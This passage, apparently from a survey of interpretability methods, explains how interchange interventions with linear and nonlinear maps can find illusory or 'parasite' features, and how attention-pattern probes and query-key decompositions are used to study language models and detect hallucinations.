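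There are only twelve such mixed pairs, and φ⁻¹ can give the required answer for each. The same coordinate of the same network then passes as the AND under one map and as the variable *a* under another. The network doesn't have to compute either variable in a usable form, because the map supplies the answers.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists but not that training can find it. In experiments with language models, training often found one. Sutter and colleagues used the indirect-object task, in which a model completes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The correct answer is "Juana". Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named.

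The experiment tested this algorithm on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy in models of every size with random weights, so the algorithm fitted models that could not have been using it. The theorem does not cover this result, because a random network does not solve the task.

Another experiment shows that nonlinear maps can hide which algorithm a network uses. The formulas (A AND B) OR (B AND C) and B AND (A OR C) always have the same value but suggest different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained some small networks to use the steps of the first formula and others to use those of the second. At the layer trained to store these steps, the correct algorithm scored nearly perfectly with linear maps, while the wrong one scored about 0.75 or 0.65. With nonlinear maps, the wrong algorithm scored almost as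 well as the correct one.

A linear map can miss a variable that the model stores nonlinearly, but an unrestricted map can appear to find variables that the model does not have. Sutter and colleagues call this the nonlinear representation dilemma. The definition of a successful interchange intervention does not specify how to choose a map between these extremes.

### The subspace illusion

Linear maps can also give false results. In the three-unit network described earlier, the hidden units hold (x, x, 0), and the output is the first unit plus twice the third. Suppose the base is x = 1 and the source is x = 3. Swapping along the sum of the last two units' directions changes the hidden state from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 2, 1), and the output becomes 1 + 2·1 = 3, as if the swap had replaced x. This happens because the swap takes the difference in the second unit, which doesn't affect the output, and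 adds half of it to the third unit, which does affect the output but is otherwise always 0.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* reports the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which of the two names occurs twice, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. It had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8, but DAS found a direction in that MLP's hidden neurons that seemed to carry the signal.

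The table shows the effect of several swaps. The first measure is the average fall in the model's preference for the correct name. This preference is the difference between the logits (the scores before softmax) of the correct and wrong names. A fall of 100% means no preference is left, and a larger fall means the model prefers the wrong name. The second measure is how often the answer changed to the wrong name.

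| Part swapped | Fall in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden neurons of the MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping the activation along the MLP direction had a much larger effect than swapping all the MLP's hidden neurons. The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation cannot affect its output. Most of the direction's effect depended on reading from these dimensions. In the residual stream, swapping the whole activation also changed the answer, as expected in a place that carries the signal. Swapping along the direction found there had an even larger effect,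 probably because DAS searches for the strongest possible effect.

The same mechanism may explain why a small, rank-one change to an MLP's weights can edit a fact even in layers that do not seem to store it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that swapping activations along one direction is approximately equivalent to such an edit. A successful edit may therefore create a new path to the output, which makes it poor evidence of where the model stored the fact.

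Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They show that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it, and they attribute the illusions seen in practice to how the experiments trained and evaluated the directions. A genuine representation can easily extend into disconnected dimensions, because three quarters of the MLP's hidden dimensions are disconnected and nothing forces a model to store a variable only in the rest.

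The toy network supports part of this objection. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* acknowledges that rotating the coordinates of the hidden layer can make the "illusory" direction the genuine one without changing the network's behaviour. A disconnected component is therefore not enough to show that a direction is false. The failure of the full MLP swap is better evidence, but it could also occur if the MLP contained two real signals about the names that normally cancel, and the direction changed only one of them. The paper considers this unlikely because its results suggest that similar directions exist in every MLP between the heads that write a signal and the heads that read it.

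### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a related error with a thought experiment. The experiment starts with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, and adds one neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. But an alignment map can combine the neuron with the direction for number, and make it look as if the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural. This kind of error can also occur without any disconnected dimensions.

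An example with two coordinates shows how this works. The gender neuron g is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", and the number coordinate n is −1 for both because both are singular. The model outputs "are" when n is positive and "is" when n is negative. The base is "the man", at (g, n) = (−1, −1), and the source is "the woman", at (1, −1).

| What the experimenter swaps | Result (g, n) | Verb |
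|---|---|---|
| g alone | (1, −1) | is |
| n alone | (−1, −1) | is |
| Both coordinates | (1, −1) | is |
| The direction halfway between them | (0, 0) | on the boundary |
| A coordinate that reads g and writes along (1, 2) | (1, 3) | are |

The last row requires an invertible linear map that is not a rotation. Such a map can use one vector, r, to read a value and another, w, to write it:

h′ = h_b + [r·(h_s − h_b)]w, with r·w = 1.

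Let r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 2). The map reads a difference of 2 in gender and adds 4 to the number coordinate. A rotation has to read and write along the same vector, so it cannot amplify the difference in this way. It can still succeed if the gender values are further apart. For example, if g were −3 and 3, swapping along the halfway direction would give (0, 2), and the verb would become "are".

Sutter and colleagues define a parasite feature as a combination of two causally unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that steers the output. They prove that some invertible linear map gives a perfect score if the first direction separates the inputs clearly enough, relative to the variation within each group, and the second steers the output reliably. The two directions can be perpendicular and concern unrelated concepts. A similar theorem for rotations requires the inputs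 to be further apart.

Their main experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than the rotations in DAS. The maps rotated the activation and then applied a linear function to two of its coordinates. With these maps, they could make the subject's gender control the number of the verb in Pythia-1B, as in the thought experiment.

The effect appeared in other models too. In Qwen2-1.5B, swaps with the new maps multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by up to about 17, compared with 8 for rotations. In GPT-2 Medium, the best rotation did about as well as the best new map, with a factor of about 12. The usual form of DAS may therefore find parasite features in some models. For comparison, real subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B gave a factor of about 74.

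Gender doesn't determine number in English, so this false result is easy to recognise. The second case is more plausible. When adding 27 and 64, a model might first compute whether the last digits carry a one. If so, swapping in the value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. A published benchmark had proposed this variable for Llama-3.1-8B, but searches using rotations had failed to find it. With the slightly more flexible maps, Sutter and colleagues found a swap at layer 20 that produced the predicted answers.

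Three further results suggest that this feature is a parasite:

- **Other amounts.** The same method could link the carry to a change of 1, 2 or any other number up to 9, instead of 10. Each version reached at least 96.6% accuracy, although no sensible method of addition would add 7 because the last digits carry.
- **Geometry.** Sums with and without a carry lay apart along one direction, while the answer changed along a perpendicular one. In real subject–verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.
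- **Removal.** Removing the two dimensions found by the map left the model's accuracy on addition at 98.8%, compared with 99.1% normally and after removing random dimensions.

The first result is the strongest, because it shows that the score would have been high even for an absurd hypothesis. The removal test is weaker, because backup components could have replaced a carry signal that the model normally uses, and because accuracy was still slightly lower than after removing random dimensions. The choice of layer is another reason for doubt. Feucht and colleagues found that the same model already had the sum after layer 18 in simpler arithmetic questions, so it may no longer use a carry at layer 20.

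Subspace illusions are parasite features in which the direction that separates the inputs has no effect on the output and the steering direction is normally inactive. Other parasite features can use a steering direction that the model relies on all the time, such as the one for number. The activation after the swap may then look like one that the model produces for other inputs, so checking only for unnatural activations could miss these features.

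### How well the safeguards work

Restricting the map's complexity rules out the lookup tables behind the theorem. In Pythia-410M, Sutter and colleagues (2025) found that linear maps approached a perfect score only late in training, and that their scores roughly tracked the model's accuracy on the indirect-object task. An eight-layer nonlinear map scored nearly perfectly at every stage, including before training. Comparing maps of different complexity is therefore more informative than reporting the best score.

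But there is no principled way to set the limit. Some of the linear maps scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even they may have supplied part of the solution. A strict limit would also reject variables that a model stores nonlinearly.

Testing on new material exposes maps that have memorised their training data. The 100% scores in random models were measured on new sentences that used the same names as the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map failed on the random version of Pythia-410M. It still scored 100% on the trained version, where the linear map also did fairly well.

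But parasite features can pass this test because they rely on directions that also apply to new words. Sutter and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B short reviews such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and trained a map to make the topic control the sentiment. Swapping the topic between food and entertainment was meant to change the model's judgement, even when the adjectives were equally positive. None of the test nouns or adjectives had appeared in training, yet the swaps made the intended judgement 37 times more likely relative to the other one.

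An untrained model provides a baseline, much as a control task does for a probe. If a map does equally well with random weights, its score is not evidence of what the trained model has learned. But parasite features may depend on steering directions that only appear during training, so a map could fail on the untrained model and still give a false result on the trained one.

A better baseline for this problem is an absurd algorithm that uses the same input variable, such as "add 7 if there is a carry". If the absurd algorithm scores as well as the serious one, the score is not evidence for either.

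The most direct safeguard is to test whether the part that distinguishes the inputs and the part that changes the output belong to one mechanism. In the example with the gender neuron, swapping g alone, n alone or both together never changes the verb. The verb changes only under a map that turns a difference in g into a change in n. After finding a successful direction, an experimenter can therefore swap the larger subspace that contains it. If the larger swap has no effect, the map may have created the connection between the two parts. In GPT-2 Small's MLP, for example, swapping every hidden neuron failed to shift the answer towards the wrong name. The test can still reject a real signal if another signal in the same subspace cancels it.

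It also helps to find the direction from the components that read it. For the indirect-object task, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* computed the change to the residual stream that would most shift the later heads' attention from one name to the other. Swapping along this direction reduced the preference for the correct name by 111.5% and changed 45.1% of answers. The direction was computed from the heads' attention scores, not by searching for a swap that changed the final answer, so the result is independent evidence that the model uses the signal along it.

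A failed check is evidence only against the particular map tested. Llama-3.1-8B could still compute a carry at another layer, or store it in a form that neither kind of map can isolate.

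## Attention patterns: concepts that lie between token positions

The probes and interventions described so far act on activations, usually at one token position. Some facts concern two positions, such as whether the current word has appeared before, or which open bracket a closing bracket matches. An attention head can compute such a fact by comparing the two positions, and the result may at first exist only as an attention weight.

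### The attention score as a product

An attention head multiplies the activation hᵢ at the current position by a learned matrix Q to get a query, and the activation hⱼ at each position up to the current one by a matrix K to get a key. The attention score is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their number of entries d:

sᵢⱼ = (Qhᵢ)·(Khⱼ)/√d.

Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

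aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(sᵢᵣ).

The table of these weights is the head's attention pattern. The head adds the sum of aᵢⱼOVhⱼ over all positions j to the residual stream at position i. The weights determine which positions the head copies from, and the matrices O and V determine what it copies.

Suppose each activation is a sum of features along directions uₘ, with strengths xₘ at the current position and yₙ at the earlier one. Multiplying out the score gives

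sᵢⱼ = Σ xₘyₙGₘₙ, with Gₘₙ = (Quₘ)·(Kuₙ)/√d.

If features are either 0 or 1, xₘyₙ is 1 only when feature m is present at one position and feature n is present at the other. Each term is therefore a conjunction across the two positions, and neither position's activation has to contain it.

Products also let a head test whether two positions match. If a word can take two values, written as +1 and −1, the product of the values at two positions is 1 when they match and −1 otherwise. This is an XOR with the sign reversed, so no linear probe can read it, even one that receives both activations. A quadratic probe could detect a match even if the model never compared the two positions, whereas an attention score is a comparison the model makes.

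In the text "Aunt Sally sang. Aunt" (ignoring the full stop), an earlier head has copied each word into the next position, so the activation at "Sally" also records that the previous word was "Aunt". A later head compares the current word (query) with the recorded previous word (key) and gives a score of 4 for a match and 0 otherwise. The last two columns show the results if the text ends in "Sally" instead.

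| Position | Previous word recorded there | Score, last word "Aunt" | Weight | Score, last word "Sally" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aunt | none | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Sally | Aunt | 4 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.02 |
| sang | Sally | 0 | 0.02 | 4 | 0.95 |
| Last word | sang | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |

The activation at the first "Sally" is the same in both texts, because attention only carries information from earlier positions to later ones. Before this head acts, the activation at the last word does not encode the match either. Afterwards, the last position holds a copy of "Sally", which the model can predict as the next word. Researchers call this kind of head an induction head.

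If the keys record the current word instead of the previous one, the head attends to the earlier occurrence itself. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) identified four first-layer heads that put 14 to 27% of their attention on the first mention of a codeword, 42 to 95 times the average for other positions.

### Two tools called attention probes

An attention-pattern probe takes the model's own attention weights as input. In a typical version, each head h in layer ℓ supplies one number x(ℓ,h), such as its weight on a particular position, and the probe computes

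Σ w(ℓ,h)·x(ℓ,h) + b.

The probe is linear, but its inputs already contain the products the model computed, so it addresses the failure in the last example, where a concept lies in the relation between token positions.

An attention-pooling probe does not read the model's attention weights. It has its own query vector θ_q, which scores the activation hₛ at every position s, and a second vector θ_v, which reads the concept. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) gives the formula in matrix form. Written out, it is

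αₛ = exp(θ_q·hₛ) / Σᵣ exp(θ_q·hᵣ), and score = Σ αₛ(θ_v·hₛ).

An attention probe helps when a concept is linearly readable at one position, but the researcher doesn't know which one. Suppose one token in a text of 100 has a value θ_v·h of 5 and the others have 0. The mean is 0.05, which noise could easily hide. If θ_q gives the important token a score of 6 and the others 0, that token receives 80% of the weight and the probe returns 4.0. *ReLope* (2026) starts θ_q near zero, so the probe begins close to a plain average and then learns which tokens matter.

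But the pooling probe cannot test whether two tokens match unless some activation already encodes the match. Its score is a weighted average of one value per token, so a text made of one A and one B scores between "A A" and "B B". If both matching texts score above the threshold, the mixed one does too. Covariance pooling, one of the options in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), uses how activations vary together across a text. If it subtracts the mean first, it can detect that two positions differ, but then the probe is again making the comparison itself rather than reading the result from an activation.

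The pooling probe's extra flexibility can improve detection. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) tried to predict hallucinations (false or unsupported statements in an answer) from the prompt alone. Attention-pooling probes did better than linear ones, although their AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.88 across settings.

An attention-pooling probe learns which tokens matter for detecting a concept, but this does not by itself solve the problem of where to steer. When *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) steers with such a probe, it adds only the direction that corresponds to θ_v and does not use what the probe learned about which tokens matter.

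The names are easy to confuse. Many papers call the pooling version simply an "attention probe". *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) uses "attention-pooling probes", in its review of earlier work, for classifiers that read the model's attention weights.

### Matching brackets

Bracket sequences are a good test because the correct pattern is known. After "([{}", the only valid closing bracket is "]", because "[" is the most recent bracket still open, known as the top of the stack. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer on sequences with 20 to 40 types of bracket. In the main models, the second-layer head put at least 98% of its weight on the top of the stack, compared with 1.3% if it had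 spread its attention evenly.

They also trained probes to read nesting depth and the distance between brackets in the tree that the nesting forms from the final activations. They then compared how well the probes read each quantity on sequences longer or more deeply nested than those used for training.

| Quantity | How they read it | Similar sequences | Longer | Deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the stack | Attention weight on its position | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |
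| Top of the stack | Linear probe on activations (accuracy) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Depth | Linear probe on activations (correlation) | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Distance | Linear map of activations (correlation) | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

A linear probe on activations also read the top of the stack perfectly under every condition (second row), so the result does not show that attention patterns generalise better than probes. By the final layer, attention has already copied the bracket's type to the position where it is used, so the relation between positions has become an ordinary feature. The attention readout still has an advantage because it has no fitted parameters and so cannot overfit.

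Sharma and colleagues then tested what the models use:

- **Masking.** They blocked the connection from the closing position to the top of the stack by setting its score to minus infinity before softmax. Accuracy on brackets at least ten positions apart fell by 0.967. Blocking a random connection lowered it by 0.014.
- **Removing probe directions.** Removing the depth direction from the activations had no effect in the harder versions of the task. Removing the two main distance dimensions had almost none, whereas removing two random dimensions lowered accuracy by 0.197.
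- **Patching.** They changed an opening bracket, which made the model predict the wrong closing bracket, and copied activations from the original run into the altered one. At the closing position, copying restored the answer only from the second layer's attention onwards.
- **Editing queries and keys.** Removing the directions found by the probes from the queries and keys lowered the attention on the top of the stack by 0.78 to 0.89, depending on how many dimensions they removed.

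Some of these tests are weaker than they look. Blocking random connections could hardly have mattered, because about 98% of the attention weight was on the correct one. Sharma and colleagues point out that restoring the activation after the last attention layer guarantees full recovery, because every later step depends only on that activation. Copying at the same position before that layer restored nothing, which is more informative.

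The query and key edits also cast doubt on the conclusion that the models do not use depth and distance, because the directions that the probes found in the final activations seem to matter earlier, when the model decides where to attend. Removing them from the final activations could not disrupt that step, since attention had already retrieved the bracket. However, the largest edit removed 32 dimensions, half the total in a 64-dimensional model, so it may have damaged the comparison between queries and keys in general.

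The same kind of network gave similar results when trained on subject–verb agreement in template sentences. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. In the fourth, the first layer retrieved part of the information, and accuracy collapsed only when both connections were blocked. Both tasks require finding one earlier token, which suits attention particularly well. Tasks that combine many pieces of information may not depend on a single connection.

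### Can attention patterns predict mistakes?

A more practical use of attention patterns is to detect hallucinations. If a model is supposed to summarise a document but attends mostly to its own previous words, it may be making things up. Lookback Lens, a method from 2024, measures this for each head with

lookback ratio = A(source) / (A(source) + A(reply)),

where A is the average weight per token on the supplied text and on the reply so far. A linear classifier combines the ratios from all heads. *AggTruth* (2025) described it as the best method then available for detecting hallucinations during generation, and found that it transferred well between tasks.

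van Dijk instead measures how concentrated each head's attention is. For a distribution over T tokens, the measure is log T minus the entropy, which is zero when attention is uniform and log T when all of it falls on one token. A classifier combines one such number per head. It does not need a source document, so it also works for factual questions.

The next table compares how well attention-based and activation-based probes predict whether an answer is correct. The last row comes from *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that answer questions about images.

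| Test | Model | Attention (AUROC) | Activations (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.835 | 0.850 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.906 | 0.823 |
| POPE, whether an object is in an image | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.725 | 0.956 |

The activation scores in the first two rows come from an earlier paper, so the set-ups may differ. The TruthfulQA result is based on only 216 answers. Removing the 50 heads with the largest weights in van Dijk's classifier did not lower its score on TriviaQA, which suggests that many heads carry overlapping information.

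The large gap in the last row depends on which probes Mann and colleagues compared. A three-layer MLP scored 0.725 using attention maps from all 32 layers, averaged over the heads in each layer. The best single-layer probe on activations scored 0.956, but a linear probe on the final activation scored only 0.620, below the attention probe. Mann and colleagues recommend layer 31 for this model, which appears to be its last layer, so it is unclear why the two activation scores differ so much.

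The attention probe was also at a disadvantage. Averaging over heads hides any head that behaves differently from the rest, and the first layer of the MLP has nearly 19 million weights for a dataset of about 1,000 questions. A better-designed probe might extract more from the same attention weights. The advantage of activations also varies with the model. The best activation probe reached 0.971 in Qwen2-VL but only 0.738 in PaliGemma.

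Across 3,090 questions, the spread of attention over the image had almost no correlation with correctness (−0.012), contrary to the popular idea that sharply focused attention is a sign of a reliable answer. A model can attend to the right region and still misinterpret it. When asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, PaliGemma attended closely to the dog and gave the wrong answer. The models do need the regions they attend to, since masking the 30% of the image that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma.

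Attention could still be useful at particular moments in a reply. *HALMES* (2026) studies the text just before a vision–language model names an object that isn't in the image. It argues for features such as the balance between attention to the image and to text. Unlike the spread of an attention map, which measures only how focused the attention is, these features measure what the model relies on.

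A further problem for attention-pattern probes is that heads with the same number can have different roles in different models. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared lookback ratios at matching layers and heads of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and found a correlation of 0.04 for the same hallucinated token. Its monitor therefore gives the same result however the heads within a layer are numbered, and depends little on exact layer numbers. Across 16 language models, the monitor detected hallucinations and harmful replies in models it had not been trained on, with an AUROC up to 14 points above the best alternative. It also receives the probabilities of the generated tokens, so attention does not account for all of its performance.

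In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026), Katzy, Popescu and colleagues looked for recurring attention patterns without deciding in advance what to measure. They treated each pattern as a 256 × 256 image and trained a vision model on 72 million of them, taken from three code-writing models, to fill in missing parts. When they clustered the results, they found known shapes, such as the diagonals of induction heads, and square structures that they had not seen described before.

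A classifier that received only the cluster of each head's pattern predicted whether the model's next token would be correct with 55 to 70% accuracy, depending on the task. Chance was 50%. Switching off the heads that mattered most to the classifier raised the model's accuracy by up to 13.6 percentage points on a test set where it had originally got half the answers wrong. Switching off more heads eventually left the model with no correct answers.

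Removing heads associated with correct answers produced small gains, as did removing heads associated with mistakes. The classifier can therefore identify heads that matter, but not whether they help or harm. Removing a head also removes everything it copies, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of its attention pattern.

### Tracing a score to pairs of features

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they don't show why a head attended where it did. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) partly explain this with the product formula above. They use an SAE to write the activations at both positions as sums of latents, plus an offset and the reconstruction error, and then multiply out the attention score. The largest terms show which pairs of latents led the head to attend from one position to the other.

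They also record how much each head contributes to each link in the graph. For a link from latent s to latent t, with strengths fₛ and fₜ and decoder directions dₛ and dₜ, the contribution of one head is

fₛfₜ(dₜ·OVdₛ) × the head's attention weight between the two positions.

They place an SAE at every layer instead of using transcoders, so that links don't pass through long chains of heads. The disadvantage is that links through MLPs are no longer exactly linear, so these links may hold only for the prompt under study.

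For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method shows that the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that copy "Sally" attend to names in general and, more specifically, to the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues reduced the latents for aunt and uncle names at "Sally", but only in the keys of 3 to 10% of the heads, which left the copied content unchanged. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

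With "Aunt Mary Sue", two pairs of latents contributed separately to the attention score. In one pair, "Mary" at the current position matched "the token after Mary" at the earlier position. In the other, the latents for names of aunts and uncles at the two positions matched each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with an aunt's name, were weak. A single query direction and a single key direction could not produce this pattern, because the product (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂) also contains the cross terms x₁y₂ and x₂y₁.

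The method also explains more of how the model answers the multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The final position attended to option B because of "correct answer" latents on that option's text, and moving these latents to another option changed the model's choice. However, reconstruction errors hid much of how the model identified 1945 as correct.

Kamath and colleagues studied how a model answers yes-or-no questions about the colour of a banana. They found that some heads attended from "yellow" to "banana" because the two fit together, and others attended from "red" to "banana" because they do not. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of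 this. The same heads also distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. Here, the main step in the computation is the product of two features, and a probe at either word before that step would not detect it.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, find such pairs without an SAE:

1. Choose a feature and collect queries with two sets of keys, one that matches the query on that feature and one that does not, keeping other features the same.
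2. For each set, average the table of products of every query entry with every key entry.
3. Subtract one table from the other, which leaves the part of the comparison due to the chosen feature.
4. Use singular value decomposition to find the main directions in the result, one set for queries and one for keys.

They applied this to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with prompts that place objects in labelled boxes and ask where one of them is. The order of the objects took up two or three dimensions in each head, and their identity took up nine or ten. Swapping either part between the keys of the correct box and another box moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. This is direct evidence that the heads use both the order and the identity of objects to retrieve a binding, as interventions on activations had suggested. The experiments did not measure whether the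 model's answer changed.

The method finds only features that the researcher thought to look for. In Lee, Belinkov and colleagues' toy model, features also became mixed when the head had too few dimensions to store them separately. In Llama, Lee and colleagues could split each attention score into a part due to order, a part due to identity and a remainder that was sometimes substantial.

Researchers can also calculate the interactions Gₘₙ from the weights alone. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) does this for every pair of SAE latents and then applies softmax, as if all the latents were present at once. This gives a quick overview of a head, but a real prompt activates only a few of those latents, so a different latent may receive the most attention.

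### Do attention weights explain the output?

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether attention weights can serve as explanations. Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that they can't, because they correlate weakly with other measures of importance and very different weights can give the same prediction (recounted in Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*). Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention is informative if the alternative weights have to be realistic.

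Attention weights alone don't measure how much each position contributes to a head's output, because they leave out what the head copies. A position with a weight of 0.9 whose copied vector has length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09 to the output, while a position with a weight of 0.1 and a copied vector of length 5 adds one of length 0.5.

Softmax also makes the weights relative. Scores of 5 and 3 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do scores of −3 and −5. A high weight may therefore reflect a strong match or only the best of several weak ones, because a head's weights must sum to 1 even when no position is relevant. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores at the competing positions, but they can't automatically identify which of those positions mattered. Another approach is to explain the difference between one position's score and the average of the others. *Singular Vectors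 of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) found that a few components account for much of this difference in several heads of Pythia models, and generally for more of it after training than before.

Interventions can answer the objection for a particular behaviour, provided that they separate the choice of position from the copied content.

| Intervention | What changes | What it can establish |
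|---|---|---|
| Switch off the head | The pattern and the copied content | The model needs the head |
| Mask one connection | One weight becomes zero and the others grow | The model needs something from that position |
| Change a feature in the queries or keys only | The pattern, but not the content available at each position | The feature directs attention, and the output depends on where the head attends |
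| Fix the pattern and change the copied content | The content only | The output depends on what the head copies |

Masking a dominant connection increases the head's other attention weights. If the masked weight was 0.98, the others become 50 times larger, so the head copies irrelevant content at an unusual strength. This could explain part of the drop in accuracy in the bracket experiment. Swapping part of the keys between two positions, as Lee, Belinkov and colleagues did, avoids the problem if the attention simply moves from one position to the other.

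Backup heads cause the opposite error. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, when some heads stopped attending to the name, others in later layers seemed to take over. When Kamath and colleagues held the attention patterns of all other heads fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect.

A successful intervention is also evidence only about the kind of text the researchers tested. Heads often behave differently on a narrow dataset than on varied text, so HeadVis, a tool Anthropic's researchers describe in the Transformer Circuits Thread, displays what a head does across a broad range of text. A head that compares "yellow" with "banana" in one prompt may have other roles elsewhere.
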